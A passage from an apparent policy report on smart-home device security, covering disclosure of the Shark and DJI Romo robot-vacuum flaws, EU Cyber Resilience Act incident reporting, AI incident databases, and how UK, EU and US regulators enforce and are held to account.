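Researchers often find a fault before criminals do, but they need somewhere to report it. The latest annual survey of manufacturers worldwide is Copper Horse's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026). IoT Insider's *Security in IoT* reports that more than half of the manufacturers gave researchers no way to report a flaw. The share with a reporting policy was 46.5% in Europe, 45.2% in North America and 34.5% in Asia. A year earlier, the worldwide share was 35.59%, according to Rowe's *Consumer IoT product vulnerability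 disclosure*.

Manufacturers are therefore making progress, but slowly. IoT Insider reports that Copper Horse, a security consultancy, expects that without regulation they might not reach full coverage until around 2040. Well-known brands seem to do better. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* describes a survey in which 28% of 75 makers of popular devices had no easily found security contact. The two surveys chose their companies differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

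No general US law requires such a contact, but the FTC has treated its absence as a failing. In 2013 it accused the phone maker HTC of, among other things, having no process for receiving researchers' reports, and HTC settled.

An ordinary owner may use a security contact too, but companies write these policies for people who can describe a flaw technically. A customer who reports that "someone keeps talking through my camera" will probably end up with the general help desk. Under the EU's new reporting rules, it matters a great deal whether anyone there passes the message to an engineer.

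### The Romo reward and the Shark delay

SharkNinja, the American maker of Shark vacuums, has a security contact. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the company promises to treat good-faith research as authorised and to resolve reported issues "quickly". In March 2026 a researcher who uses the name tokay0 reported a serious flaw. According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), the company acknowledged the report that month.

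The flaw resembled the one in DJI's Romo. Each Shark vacuum used a certificate to prove to Amazon's cloud that it was a genuine robot, but the cloud settings let some of those certificates reach other people's robots. Tokay0 bought two vacuums and used a certificate from one to control the other. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) explains that, on models with the right hardware, this gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

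Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that tokay0 counted more than 1.5 million Shark robots, by serial number, while monitoring one region of Amazon's cloud for a day. About 674,000 of them replied in a way that suggested they would accept such commands. Tokay0 observed the robots without breaking into them, so 674,000 is an estimate of how many an attacker might have reached, not a count of actual break-ins.

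Researchers commonly give a company 90 days before they publish a flaw. Tokay0 waited about four months and published on 13 July. Four days later, *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) described the flaw as still unpatched. SharkNinja patched it on 20 July, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). By 24 July, SharkNinja had told the review site Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

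The company left the flaw open for four months after a private report, then fixed it a week after a public one. The fix was a change on the company's cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. That makes the delay harder to excuse, though a company with over a million robots online would need to test even a small change to their permissions. Publishing was also risky, because for a week strangers could read about a flaw that owners could not fix. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

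Azdoufal, who found the Romo fault, was treated better, at least financially. He shared an email in which DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries. DroneDJ reports that DJI then confirmed it had paid a researcher, but DJI named neither the person nor the finding. DJI says two independent researchers reported the fault through its reward programme, which has run for nearly a decade and received reports from more than 300 people. The promised $30,000 is about $4 for each of the 7,000 exposed robots, which is very little compared with the cost of a serious breach.

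Rewards for reporting security flaws vary widely. Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1 humanoid, paid $6,700 to Olivier Laflamme, who had found a way to take over the robot from within Bluetooth range. Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer, even if someone else owned the robot. Unitree fixed that in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings, and he praised its security team for responding quickly.

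A reward encourages researchers to take their findings to the manufacturer instead of selling them, but it doesn't oblige the manufacturer to act. DJI finished its repair only after a journalist had watched the robots send data to Azdoufal's laptop, and SharkNinja finished its own only after tokay0 had gone public. Two cases can't prove that publicity led the companies to finish their repairs, but they suggest that a researcher who reports privately needs a deadline and the freedom to publish once it passes.

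Many robot flaws have no confirmed fix. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the group found evidence of a fix for 127 of 255 robot flaws (about 50%), compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Manufacturers may have fixed some of the others without announcing it.

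Researchers can turn to a public security agency if a company ignores them. In the US this is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and in the EU it is the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). These agencies can contact the manufacturer and publish a warning. In September 2026 CISA warned of flaws in two eufy vacuums that could let an outsider run commands, and told owners of both to update to version 1.6.4 or later. 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how CISA publicly corrected the version numbers on 27 October, to 1.4.6 or later for the Omni C20 and 3.1.36 for the X10 Pro. For about a month, the owner of an X10 Pro with version 2 would have thought it was safe.

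### What manufacturers must report in the EU

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event since 11 September 2026. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. The other is a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as a break-in at the server that sends out updates. Manufacturers do not have to report a dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited.

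In an invented case, a customer emails a Finnish lock maker on Monday 4 January 2027 and attaches a video of a stranger opening the front door with a phone.

1. The clock starts when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that the event is reportable. The lock maker's engineers reach that point at 2 pm on Monday.
2. Within 24 hours, by 2 pm on Tuesday, the company must send an early warning. It only has to indicate what kind of event this is and in which EU countries the lock is available.
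3. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, by 2 pm on Thursday, it must send a fuller notification that describes the flaw and what it has done or plans to do about it.
4. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. If the company releases one on 20 January, the report is due by 3 February. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, whether or not the company has finished its repairs.

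Only the manufacturer files these reports, but a user can start the process. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a customer complaint, a retailer's message or a news story can make a company aware, just as its own engineers can. A customer who suspects a break-in should therefore write to the manufacturer, describe the evidence and keep a dated copy. The copy may show that the company knew earlier than it later claims.

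The fourth step is weak because the last deadline for reporting an exploited flaw depends on when the company produces a fix. A company that takes a year to fix the flaw can also take a year to complete its report. The separate duty to fix flaws without delay does not apply until December 2027.

The lock maker submits all its reports through one website, the Single Reporting Platform, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. That team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale and gives market surveillance authorities the information they need. A manufacturer with no EU base, such as one selling cheap cameras directly from abroad, reports in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that,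 of its importer, then its distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country where it has the most users.

A CSIRT may delay sharing a report for security reasons, for example if wider circulation could help attackers before a fix is ready. In especially sensitive cases, even ENISA at first receives only an outline. These exceptions are sensible if they are brief, since anyone who knows about an unfixed flaw could leak it.

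### What users learn

The manufacturer must tell affected users about the flaw or incident and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves. Where appropriate, it must tell all users. Article 14 sets no deadline in hours for this, and a private message is enough. If the manufacturer fails to inform users in time, the CSIRT may do so. After consulting the manufacturer, the CSIRT can also inform the public about a severe incident or require the manufacturer to do so. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows this when public awareness is needed to limit the damage or is otherwise in the public interest.

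If a stranger gains access to a smart lock, the company would presumably tell the lock's owner but might not tell a lodger without an account, even though the stranger could open the lodger's door too. If the stranger also obtained personal data, data protection law requires the data controller to inform anyone at high risk, whether or not they have an account.

The reporting duty also covers devices that reached the market years before the Act, including those whose support has ended. If a manufacturer learns now that intruders are watching through a camera it stopped supporting in 2022, it has to report this and warn the people affected, who can then unplug the camera. It doesn't have to repair the camera. This may be the most useful part of the Act so far for owners of old equipment. The main limit is that a company doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September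 2026.

Both vacuum flaws came to light before the duty began. Even if it had been in force, SharkNinja could have left its flaw open for four months without having to tell ENISA or its customers, because there was no evidence that criminals had exploited it. The Romo case is less clear. Azdoufal was not malicious, so the flaw was probably not "actively exploited", but a severe incident does not require a malicious actor. DJI might therefore have had to report that an outsider could see into thousands of homes.

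### The platform's first months

ENISA's reporting platform opened on schedule, but only just. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) noted that ENISA had not published the platform's web address six days before the deadline. All 27 member states had named a CSIRT to receive reports. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page records an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November.

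ENISA does not appear to have published a count of reports from the first months. It must produce a report on trends every two years, with the first due in September 2028. There is no public register, so customers cannot check whether a manufacturer reported an attack. In the US, by contrast, CISA keeps a public, searchable and dated catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. It had 1,695 entries on 4 September 2026, though most of the recent additions concern business software.

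Some of the platform's early problems were minor. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, explains that the countdown for the second report started when the company filed its first, not when it became aware of the event. If the lock maker filed its early warning at 3 pm on Monday, the screen would show the next report as due at 3 pm on Wednesday, 23 hours too early. The platform was available only in English, and companies had to type in each report by hand.

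The lack of penalties may matter more. According to ComplexDiscovery, the Act allows fines only from 11 December 2027, because the article on penalties is not among those that took effect early. No authority had confirmed that reading. Even after that date, micro and small companies cannot be fined under the Act for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they can be fined for missing the later ones. If that reading is right, a manufacturer that does not report an attack in 2026 risks its reputation and perhaps a data protection fine, but no fine under this Act.

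Users can't file reports on the platform yet. Article 15 lets anyone voluntarily report vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses, but ENISA hasn't built that function. For now, ENISA directs everyone except manufacturers to their national CSIRT. This works better for a researcher with a technical write-up than for an ordinary user, such as a parent who has heard a strange voice in the nursery.

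### Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases collect AI incidents scattered across news sites, company statements and court files. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which relies mainly on news reports. Neither can order a recall or obtain compensation, but regulators and buyers can use them to check whether a failure has happened before.

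Their labels need careful interpretation. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*, the monitor's entry on the Romo, classifies the event as an AI incident in which "material" harm occurred. The page marks this reasoning as AI-generated and notes that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The fault was in a server's permissions and would have existed even if the robots had steered by fixed rules instead of AI. Azdoufal's laptop received strangers' data, but DJI found no evidence of misuse. A count of AI incidents would include the Romo alongside a robot that injured a child, which would make the total hard to interpret.

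Counts of reports can also mislead because they don't account for sales. If a database holds 50 complaints about one doorbell brand and ten about another, the first brand may have sold five times as many doorbells. News coverage distorts the counts too, because journalists are more likely to cover a hobbyist steering a vacuum with a games controller than a camera mistaking a courier for someone else.

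### Problems that no channel handles well

Bias is the clearest gap in these reporting channels. A courier in the EU who learns that a doorbell falsely matched them can complain to the data protection authority that the household or the manufacturer holds inaccurate data about them. Equality bodies can help only where discrimination law applies, and it seldom covers a courier at a stranger's door. In much of the US, the courier can only file a report in the FTC's database. All these channels rely on individual complaints, and one person's experience cannot reveal a pattern. Most people never learn that a doorbell misidentified them, so even many complaints would not show how error rates differ between groups.

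Abuse by a partner is also hard to report. A husband who spies through his own account exploits no vulnerability, so a security contact has nothing to fix. The victim can go to the police or a domestic abuse service, but they may not know how the device works. The manufacturer does know, but its help desk will often ask for proof that the caller controls the account, and the husband has the login.

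The position may be better after a separation. Suppose a woman removes her former partner from a camera she owns, but his app still works and he keeps watching. He is using a flaw in the access controls without the owner's permission, which could well count as an actively exploited vulnerability. If so, her written complaint could start the 24-hour clock. Nobody seems to have tested this argument. The manufacturer would also have to be careful about whom it warns, because a warning sent to everyone who has ever used the camera would reach the man too.

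US and EU rules treat near misses differently. If a kitchen robot puts a tissue box on a lit burner and the father snatches it away, he can report this to SaferProducts.gov in the US or through Safety Gate in the EU, since both accept reports of a risk. A US manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. In the EU, manufacturers must report accidents only if they cause death or serious effects on someone's health or safety. They must also inform the authorities if they conclude that a product is a risk, but a single near miss like this one may not lead them to that conclusion.

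One model is the confidential system NASA has run since 1976, through which pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and close calls. NASA removes the names before analysing the reports, and the aviation regulator usually does not penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. A home robot company has less reason to take part in such a system, because its near misses could become evidence in a liability case. The Cyber Resilience Act eases this concern slightly, because reporting does not in itself increase the reporter's liability, though the facts in the report can still count against the company.

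*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for people who report them, and a system for sending one report to every company affected. The paper counts more than security holes as flaws, so a report could cover a model that treats some neighbourhoods as more suspicious than others. Sending the report to several companies would suit the smart home, where a doorbell's manufacturer may be unable to correct a model it rents from another company.

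The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government in 2024 to ask regulators where the worst gaps in incident reporting were and to build the capacity to monitor incidents centrally. The OECD has published common criteria for describing AI incidents so that databases in different countries can be compared. Both would help officials see patterns, but neither would help the courier find out whom to contact.

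The EU's proposed changes to digital law would simplify reporting for companies first, by creating a single entry point for reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, the GDPR and other rules. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the different thresholds and deadlines would remain. A similar entry point for the public would probably help more people. A householder would describe what happened once, and trained staff would send the report to the data protection authority, the product safety authority or the CSIRT, and direct anyone in danger to specialist help.

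Such a service would cost money and attract weak complaints, including some from feuding neighbours. Staff would also have to be careful about what they passed on, since sending a copy of a complaint to the account holder could put a victim at risk. But authorities already have to sort misdirected complaints, and at present a person who complains to the wrong authority may have to start again.

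## What are regulators responsible for, and have they done it?

A complaint is of little use unless the authority that receives it is able and willing to act on it. Regulators set rules for connected devices, check products, punish breaches and answer complaints. Several bodies usually share this work, and a country can do one part of it well and another badly.

### One camera, several authorities

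Suppose a Chinese company sells an indoor camera through an online marketplace to households in Utrecht, Leeds and Omaha. Every unit has the same password, the company's server lets customers see each other's video, and the listing advertises encryption that the camera doesn't have.

| Task | Netherlands | UK | Nebraska, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | The European Parliament and Council, with details from the Commission | Parliament and ministers | Congress, the state legislature and, for radio equipment, the FCC |
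| Check cameras on sale | RDI, the digital infrastructure inspectorate | The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) | Nobody routinely checks their security |
| Punish the shared password | RDI | OPSS | The FTC or the state attorney general |
| Punish the leaking server | The data protection authority | The data protection authority | The FTC or the state attorney general |
| Punish the false promise | ACM, the consumer authority | The Competition and Markets Authority | The FTC or the state attorney general |
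| Answer the owner's complaint | The data protection authority, about the server | The data protection authority, about the server | Nobody has to resolve it |

The owner in Utrecht may need to contact three authorities, because each specializes in a different fault. The owner in Omaha has fewer to choose from, but no American authority is likely to examine the camera until something has gone wrong.

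Overlapping responsibilities can be useful if the regulators cooperate. The Dutch regulators ACM and RDI both have an interest in software updates, ACM because buyers are entitled to them and RDI because they keep devices secure. Together they commissioned a study of 15 smart-home devices, which RDI's *Updates Domotica* (2024) describes. It was their first joint study, according to Security Management's *Consumenten onvoldoende ingelicht over werking slimme apparaten*. The study found that technical security was mostly adequate, but that buyers often got poor information and manufacturers did not always deliver updates. The Dutch government has told parliament that RDI will also supervise the Cyber Resilience Act, so from December 2027 RDI and the data protection authority could both take action over a leaking server. The EU's Court of Justice held in *bpost* (2022) that two authorities may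 punish the same conduct if their laws serve different aims and they coordinate.

British regulators' duties leave gaps that are hard to notice. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) checks a device's password but has no rules for the server it connects to. The data protection authority can punish a company whose server leaks personal data, but it does not test cameras on sale. Neither would normally have looked for a fault like the one in DJI's Romo robot vacuum. No British authority has a clear duty to check how often a doorbell misidentifies people. OPSS has begun to study AI in home devices, with case studies on home robots and AI toys and a joint project with the energy regulator, Ofgem, on the hazards of AI in connected devices.

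### Britain has checked devices but published no penalties

OPSS has had strong powers over connected devices since April 2024. It can order a company to correct a breach, stop selling a product or recall it, according to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024). It can also fine a company without going to a criminal court, and add a daily penalty if the breach continues.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) does not seem to have used its powers under the device-security law. Its four published lists of enforcement actions covering April 2024 to March 2026 contain 27 notices and two prosecutions, none of them under that law. Fifteen of the 29 actions concerned building products, and the largest fine, £240,000, went to a yacht maker that had not properly checked the origin of its timber.

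The lists may be incomplete, because they omit a formal notice that OPSS says it served on the appliance maker Haier over tumble dryers that could catch fire. But OPSS's annual report describes its device-security work in 2025/26 as "building evidence for future enforcement", which suggests that enforcement had not yet started.

That year, OPSS completed more than 100 assessments of connected products and checked over 200 manufacturers' policies for handling reports of security flaws. It says it helped companies correct the breaches it found, but it doesn't say how many products failed. It was more open about makers of toughened glass. It inspected 28 of them, reported that none could at first produce a compliant declaration of performance, and served nine notices banning sales.

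OPSS can reasonably argue that advice often works faster than punishment. A company that adds a missing security contact after one email has complied, whereas a contested fine could take a year. OPSS's *Regulations* also says that its approach takes account of how new the law is, but that argument is getting weaker. The ban on shared passwords had been in force for nearly two years when the latest list ended, and manufacturers had known since 2018 that the government wanted them to stop using such passwords.

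OPSS has also been patient with makers of electric-car chargers, which have their own cybersecurity rules. It accepts time-limited promises to comply, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The MP had asked whether OPSS enforces the rules equally on all manufacturers, so that companies that comply do not lose out. The concern is fair because manufacturers that have paid for security have to compete with those that have not yet done so.

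The Haier case shows that OPSS can be tougher. More than 103,000 dryers were at risk of catching fire, and Haier had already started a repair programme. OPSS's engineers traced the fault to deteriorating wiring and decided that the repair was inadequate. OPSS made Haier stop the programme and contact customers, and Haier then began a revised one. Fire risks are easier to demonstrate in a laboratory than privacy risks, and ministers hear about them sooner.

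### European inspectors find many bad products, but seldom insecure ones

EU law requires national authorities to take corrective action against radio equipment that breaks the rules (Product Compliance Institute, *EU*, 2025), and some of them inspect on a large scale. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (2026) checked nearly 2,100 types of equipment in shops in 2025 and found that 58% did not comply. It also found 1,266 non-compliant types on sale online. In Ireland, ComReg inspected 10,318 products, and 63% failed (*Product Safety Unit Annual Report 2025*). ComReg opened 47 investigations, banned sales of six products and recalled one.

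These failure rates don't describe everything on sale, because inspectors concentrate on goods they already suspect. They are also a poor measure of security, because a correctly labelled camera can still have an open server. The German faults included missing CE marks and radio interference, and 78% of the products that failed in Ireland had no CE mark.

The EU's alert system, Safety Gate, has the same limitation. National authorities issued 4,671 alerts about dangerous products in 2025, up 13% and the most on record, according to IP Helpdesk's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026). EUbusiness' *Cosmetics the most dangerous products on EU market* reports that 36% of the alerts were about cosmetics, 16% toys and 11% electrical appliances. In one alert that year, Germany listed a set of four surveillance cameras because they could give someone an electric shock.

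No EU-wide total for recalls over hacking appears to exist. The best-known case is from 2019, when Iceland reported a children's smartwatch made by the German company Enox because strangers could track and contact the child wearing it. ITPro's *Children's smartwatch recalled due to "serious" hacking risk* reports that Enox planned to appeal and said the authorities had tested a version no longer on sale. In 2017, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla as a hidden listening device.

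This is partly because, until recently, it was legally unclear whether a product could be "dangerous" merely because someone might hack it. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, expressly treats cybersecurity as part of safety where an attack could put people at risk. Security rules for radio equipment took effect in August 2025. The next two annual reports should show whether inspectors are using these rules.

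### American cases are few, and the largest sums come from the largest firms

At least eight FTC cases between 2013 and 2025 concerned the privacy or security of household devices. They involved TRENDnet cameras, ASUS and D-Link routers, Vizio televisions, Tapplock locks, Ring, Alexa and an Apitor toy robot. Four ended without payment, and the FTC suspended Apitor's $500,000 penalty because the company could not pay. The other three brought in $33 million, more than nine-tenths of it from Amazon over Ring and Alexa.

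The states have become more active. According to Dissent, New York's $450,000 settlement over eufy cameras followed findings that anyone with the right link could open some video streams without logging in. Hunton's *NY Attorney General Secures $450,000 Settlement over eufy Home Security Camera* traces the investigation to a security researcher's disclosure in November 2022, more than two years before the settlement. In December 2025, Texas sued five television makers, including Samsung and Sony, over software that records what people watch.

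In August 2026, Nebraska settled with the distributors Resideo and ADI, which it had accused of marketing vulnerable Dahua and Hikvision cameras as safe. The companies agreed to pay $400,000 (Vail, 2026, *Resideo, ADI Agree to End Nebraska Sales of Certain Chinese-Made Surveillance Products*). Part of the money will fund refunds for people who bought the products within the last four years (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI*). The companies also agreed to stop selling the two brands in Nebraska, but the settlement does not prevent them from selling the same cameras in neighboring Iowa.

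The next table shows how long each company takes to earn the amount it agreed to pay.

| Case | Payment | Annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and Alexa, FTC, 2023 | $30.8 million | Amazon, $575 billion | 28 minutes |
| eufy, New York, 2025 | $450,000 | Anker, the group behind eufy, about $3.4 billion | Just over an hour |
| Google, Texas, 2025 | $1.375 billion | Alphabet, $350 billion | About a day and a half |
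| Resideo and ADI, Nebraska, 2026 | $400,000 | Resideo, about $6.8 billion | About half an hour |

The comparison is a little unfair to the smaller states. Nebraska has about 0.6% of the US population, so the same payment per resident nationwide would total about $68 million, or 1% of Resideo's revenue. On the same basis, New York's settlement would be less than $8 million. Europe's maximum penalty is much higher, at 2.5% of revenue, or over $14 billion for Amazon, but no authority can impose it until the Cyber Resilience Act's penalties apply.

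Several states are now pursuing the camera company Lorex, which Dahua used to own. Nebraska's attorney general accuses Lorex of deceiving customers about serious security flaws (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Hilgers Sues Lorex for Selling Cameras*). Missouri alleges that Lorex hid its continuing ties to Dahua, which the US Defense Department has designated a Chinese military company (Insurance Journal, *Missouri Sues Baby Monitor Manufacturer for Alleged Links to Chinese Military*, 2026). Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Its lawsuit was the state's third in three days in a campaign aimed at China, after suits against the router maker TP-Link and the drone company Anzu Robotics, according to the television station KXXV. No court has decided whether the allegations against Lorex are true.

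State attorneys general choose their own cases, and most are elected. Suing a company with links to the Chinese military is popular, while a careless American manufacturer may attract less attention. But states have also brought cases against the American companies Google and Roku.

### Why the states matter more now

In mid-2026 the US Supreme Court allowed the president to dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, according to the law blog Retail Consumer Products Law. Supporters of the ruling say an elected president should control officials who enforce the law. Critics fear a company with friends in the White House could escape an investigation. The FTC has continued to bring cases, including the August 2026 order over "Active Listening", but its priorities can now change more quickly to match the president's.

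In 2025 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission told Congress of plans to cut its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. By autumn 2025 the Consumer Product Safety Commission had only one of its five commissioners left. The states can fill some of the gap, but a household's protection then depends on where it lives.

### Too many products and too few inspectors

OPSS began 2025/26 with a budget of £67 million and estimates that 306,890 businesses fall under its rules. That is about £218 per business, and the budget must also cover building products, which the estimate excludes. OPSS laboratories assessed 756 items during the year, but its named priorities, such as tumble dryers, sunglasses and teeth whiteners, do not include the security of connected devices.

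Thorough testing also takes time. OPSS checked 15 models of electric-car charger against the rules on safety, security and function, and recorded 70 results for each. Regulators could not test every camera on a large marketplace this way, so they have to sample. They could start with devices that send video or sound out of the home.

Sellers abroad are a bigger problem. OPSS's lists include six notices to sellers in China, some of which required recalls. In all six cases the marketplace removed the listing, but a British authority has little power over a small company in Zhengzhou that ignores an order to contact its customers. The FCC had similar trouble with Eken, a Hong Kong doorbell maker. In November 2024 the FCC proposed fining Eken $734,872 (DataGuidance's *USA*), mainly because the company had given a false address for its required US agent.

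Marketplaces are easier to reach. Since December 2024, EU law has required them to act within two working days when an authority orders them to remove a dangerous product. The Commission also runs software that searches for listings of products already on Safety Gate. In 2025 it checked over 1.6 million websites and found more than 20,800 such listings (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). The software cannot find an insecure camera that nobody has tested. Removal also doesn't always last. The Bundesnetzagentur still found smartwatches on sale that were already on Safety Gate for having a fake blood sugar measurement function.

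Customs officers can stop products before they reach a marketplace's warehouse. German customs referred 8,202 suspicious consignments to the Bundesnetzagentur in 2025, up from 5,005 the year before, and about 89% of them failed. Customs checks work well for catching a missing label, but an officer cannot tell from the box whether a camera's server is secure.

In the US, the Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled in 2024 that Amazon is a distributor of goods that other sellers store in its warehouses, which makes it responsible for recalling them. Amazon challenged the ruling in court in 2025. Britain passed a law in 2025 that allows ministers to put new duties on marketplaces, and the government began consulting on those duties in March 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS Delivery Report 2025-2026* notes that the government also proposed civil fines for breaches of general product safety law,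 like those the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) can already impose under the device-security law.

The bodies that set the rules are at fault for some failures. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, so inspectors cannot enforce them before December 2027. In the United States, products still do not carry the Cyber Trust Mark.

### Who holds a regulator to account?

A company normally gets 10 days to respond before OPSS serves a notice, and it can appeal to an independent tribunal afterwards. If OPSS wrongly orders a company to recall a product or stop selling it, and the company was not to blame for the mistake, OPSS may have to pay compensation. OPSS must decide on a claim within 45 days. It also holds a forum for businesses twice a year and has an external reviewer who examines how it handles their complaints and appeals.

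A household that thinks OPSS should have acted has no comparable rights. Consumer groups such as Which? meet OPSS every quarter and can challenge its work, but they cannot make it serve a notice. OPSS may therefore have to pay if it wrongly bans a camera, but not if it wrongly leaves one on sale. It is right to protect companies from mistaken bans, but this imbalance gives a regulator a reason to be cautious about imposing them.

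Parliament can hold OPSS to account to some extent, because OPSS is part of a government department and a minister has to answer for it. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported gaps in regulators' powers over online sales in *Protecting consumers from unsafe products* (2021). The law that could close those gaps came four years later. Naming the businesses that OPSS acts against also matters, but OPSS has done this as a general practice only since February 2021 (OPSS, 2018).

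People have stronger rights against a data protection authority. In the EU, they can go to court if it ignores their complaint or they disagree with its decision. The privacy group noyb complained about Spotify in 2019, and after years without a decision it took the Swedish regulator to court and won. The regulator fined Spotify 58 million kronor (about €5 million) in 2023. That December, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that courts must be able to review the substance of a regulator's decision as well as its procedure.

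But a court will not necessarily order a regulator to impose a penalty. In 2024 the Court of Justice considered a German savings bank whose employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. It held that the regulator did not have to fine the bank or take other corrective action if the bank had already dealt with the problem and such action was unnecessary. A Ring customer in Europe whose video an employee had watched could get the same ruling.

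British complainants have less power. A tribunal can order the data protection authority to make progress on a complaint, but the Court of Appeal held in *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023) that the authority need not decide whether every complaint is justified. US courts generally will not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action, under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).

Getting damages from a regulator is harder still. In *Paul* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German rule that the banking supervisor acted only in the public interest, which prevented depositors from suing over poor supervision. English common law is similar. US law protects federal agencies from claims over matters of judgement, although *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) allowed a claim that officials had skipped a mandatory step when licensing a vaccine.

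There is a good argument for this protection. If OPSS had to compensate everyone harmed by a product it had not inspected, one faulty camera model could use up its budget, and taxpayers would pay for a manufacturer's carelessness. The argument is weaker when an authority knows about a specific danger, has a clear duty to act and does nothing. *Berkovitz* is roughly right, because it protects decisions about priorities without excusing officials who ignore a binding instruction.

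### Public enforcement or private lawsuits?

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, since each company can then choose its own precautions. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it causes or would probably escape being sued.

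Both conditions that favour regulation are common in the smart home. A small camera company may have few assets, and people seldom discover that a stranger has watched them. Even those who do may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Regulators can buy the camera and test it without waiting for a victim.

The threat of a fine has to be credible, though. In the earlier example, a manufacturer could fix a flaw in 100,000 cameras for €50,000. If it has a one in 50 chance of being fined €400,000, the expected fine is €8,000, so a manufacturer that considered only these costs would leave the flaw alone. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed €2.5 million to make the repair worthwhile. Regulators could get the same effect by inspecting more often, without ruining the few companies that get caught.

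Little research measures deterrence in the market for connected devices, but evidence from other fields suggests that inspections and fines work. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with similar ones they had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one extra fine on a paper mill cut violations across the state by about two-thirds the next year, with most of the drop at mills other than the one fined.

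Publicity can cost even less. Johnson estimated in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that one press release about a serious workplace safety violation improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. Most of the improvement was at other workplaces nearby, whose managers read the local news. A camera maker in Shenzhen may care less about a British press release, but Amazon and the big retailers that sell its cameras would notice. OPSS could publish the failure rate from its 100 device assessments at almost no cost.

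Punishing individuals may also deter violations, because a manager can treat a corporate fine as a business expense but not a prison term. In June 2025 a US court imposed the first prison sentences for failing to report a dangerous product. Two former executives of a company that sold dehumidifiers prone to catching fire each received more than three years.

The best evidence that private lawsuits deter companies comes from face recognition. Google withholds its feature in Illinois, where the people scanned can sue, but offers it in Texas, where only the attorney general can, even after its payment to that state. The evidence is thin because Ring withholds its feature in both states, but the possibility of thousands of private claims seems to worry Google more than another lawsuit from Texas.

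Private lawsuits also help when a regulator has lost interest or staff. Buyers of Lorex cameras filed a class action in January 2026, five months before Missouri sued (*Lorex Home Security Cameras Made With Tech From Banned Chinese Company*). If the buyers win, the money should go to them, whereas a state often keeps the penalties it collects.

The main objection to product liability lawsuits is their cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar that injured people receive. They doubted that lawsuits make widely sold products much safer, because regulators and customers already watch them. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that this underrates what lawsuits achieve, including giving injured people a right to hold a company to account. Polinsky and Shavell's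 argument is also weaker for home cameras, because customers cannot see a server fault and regulators have rarely looked for one.

Public and private enforcement can also support each other. If RDI tested a camera and published a finding that it broke a mandatory security rule, someone injured by an intruder who used the camera could cite that finding in court. Under the new Product Liability Directive, the court would then presume the camera defective. A private letter advising the manufacturer to improve would give the injured person no evidence to use.
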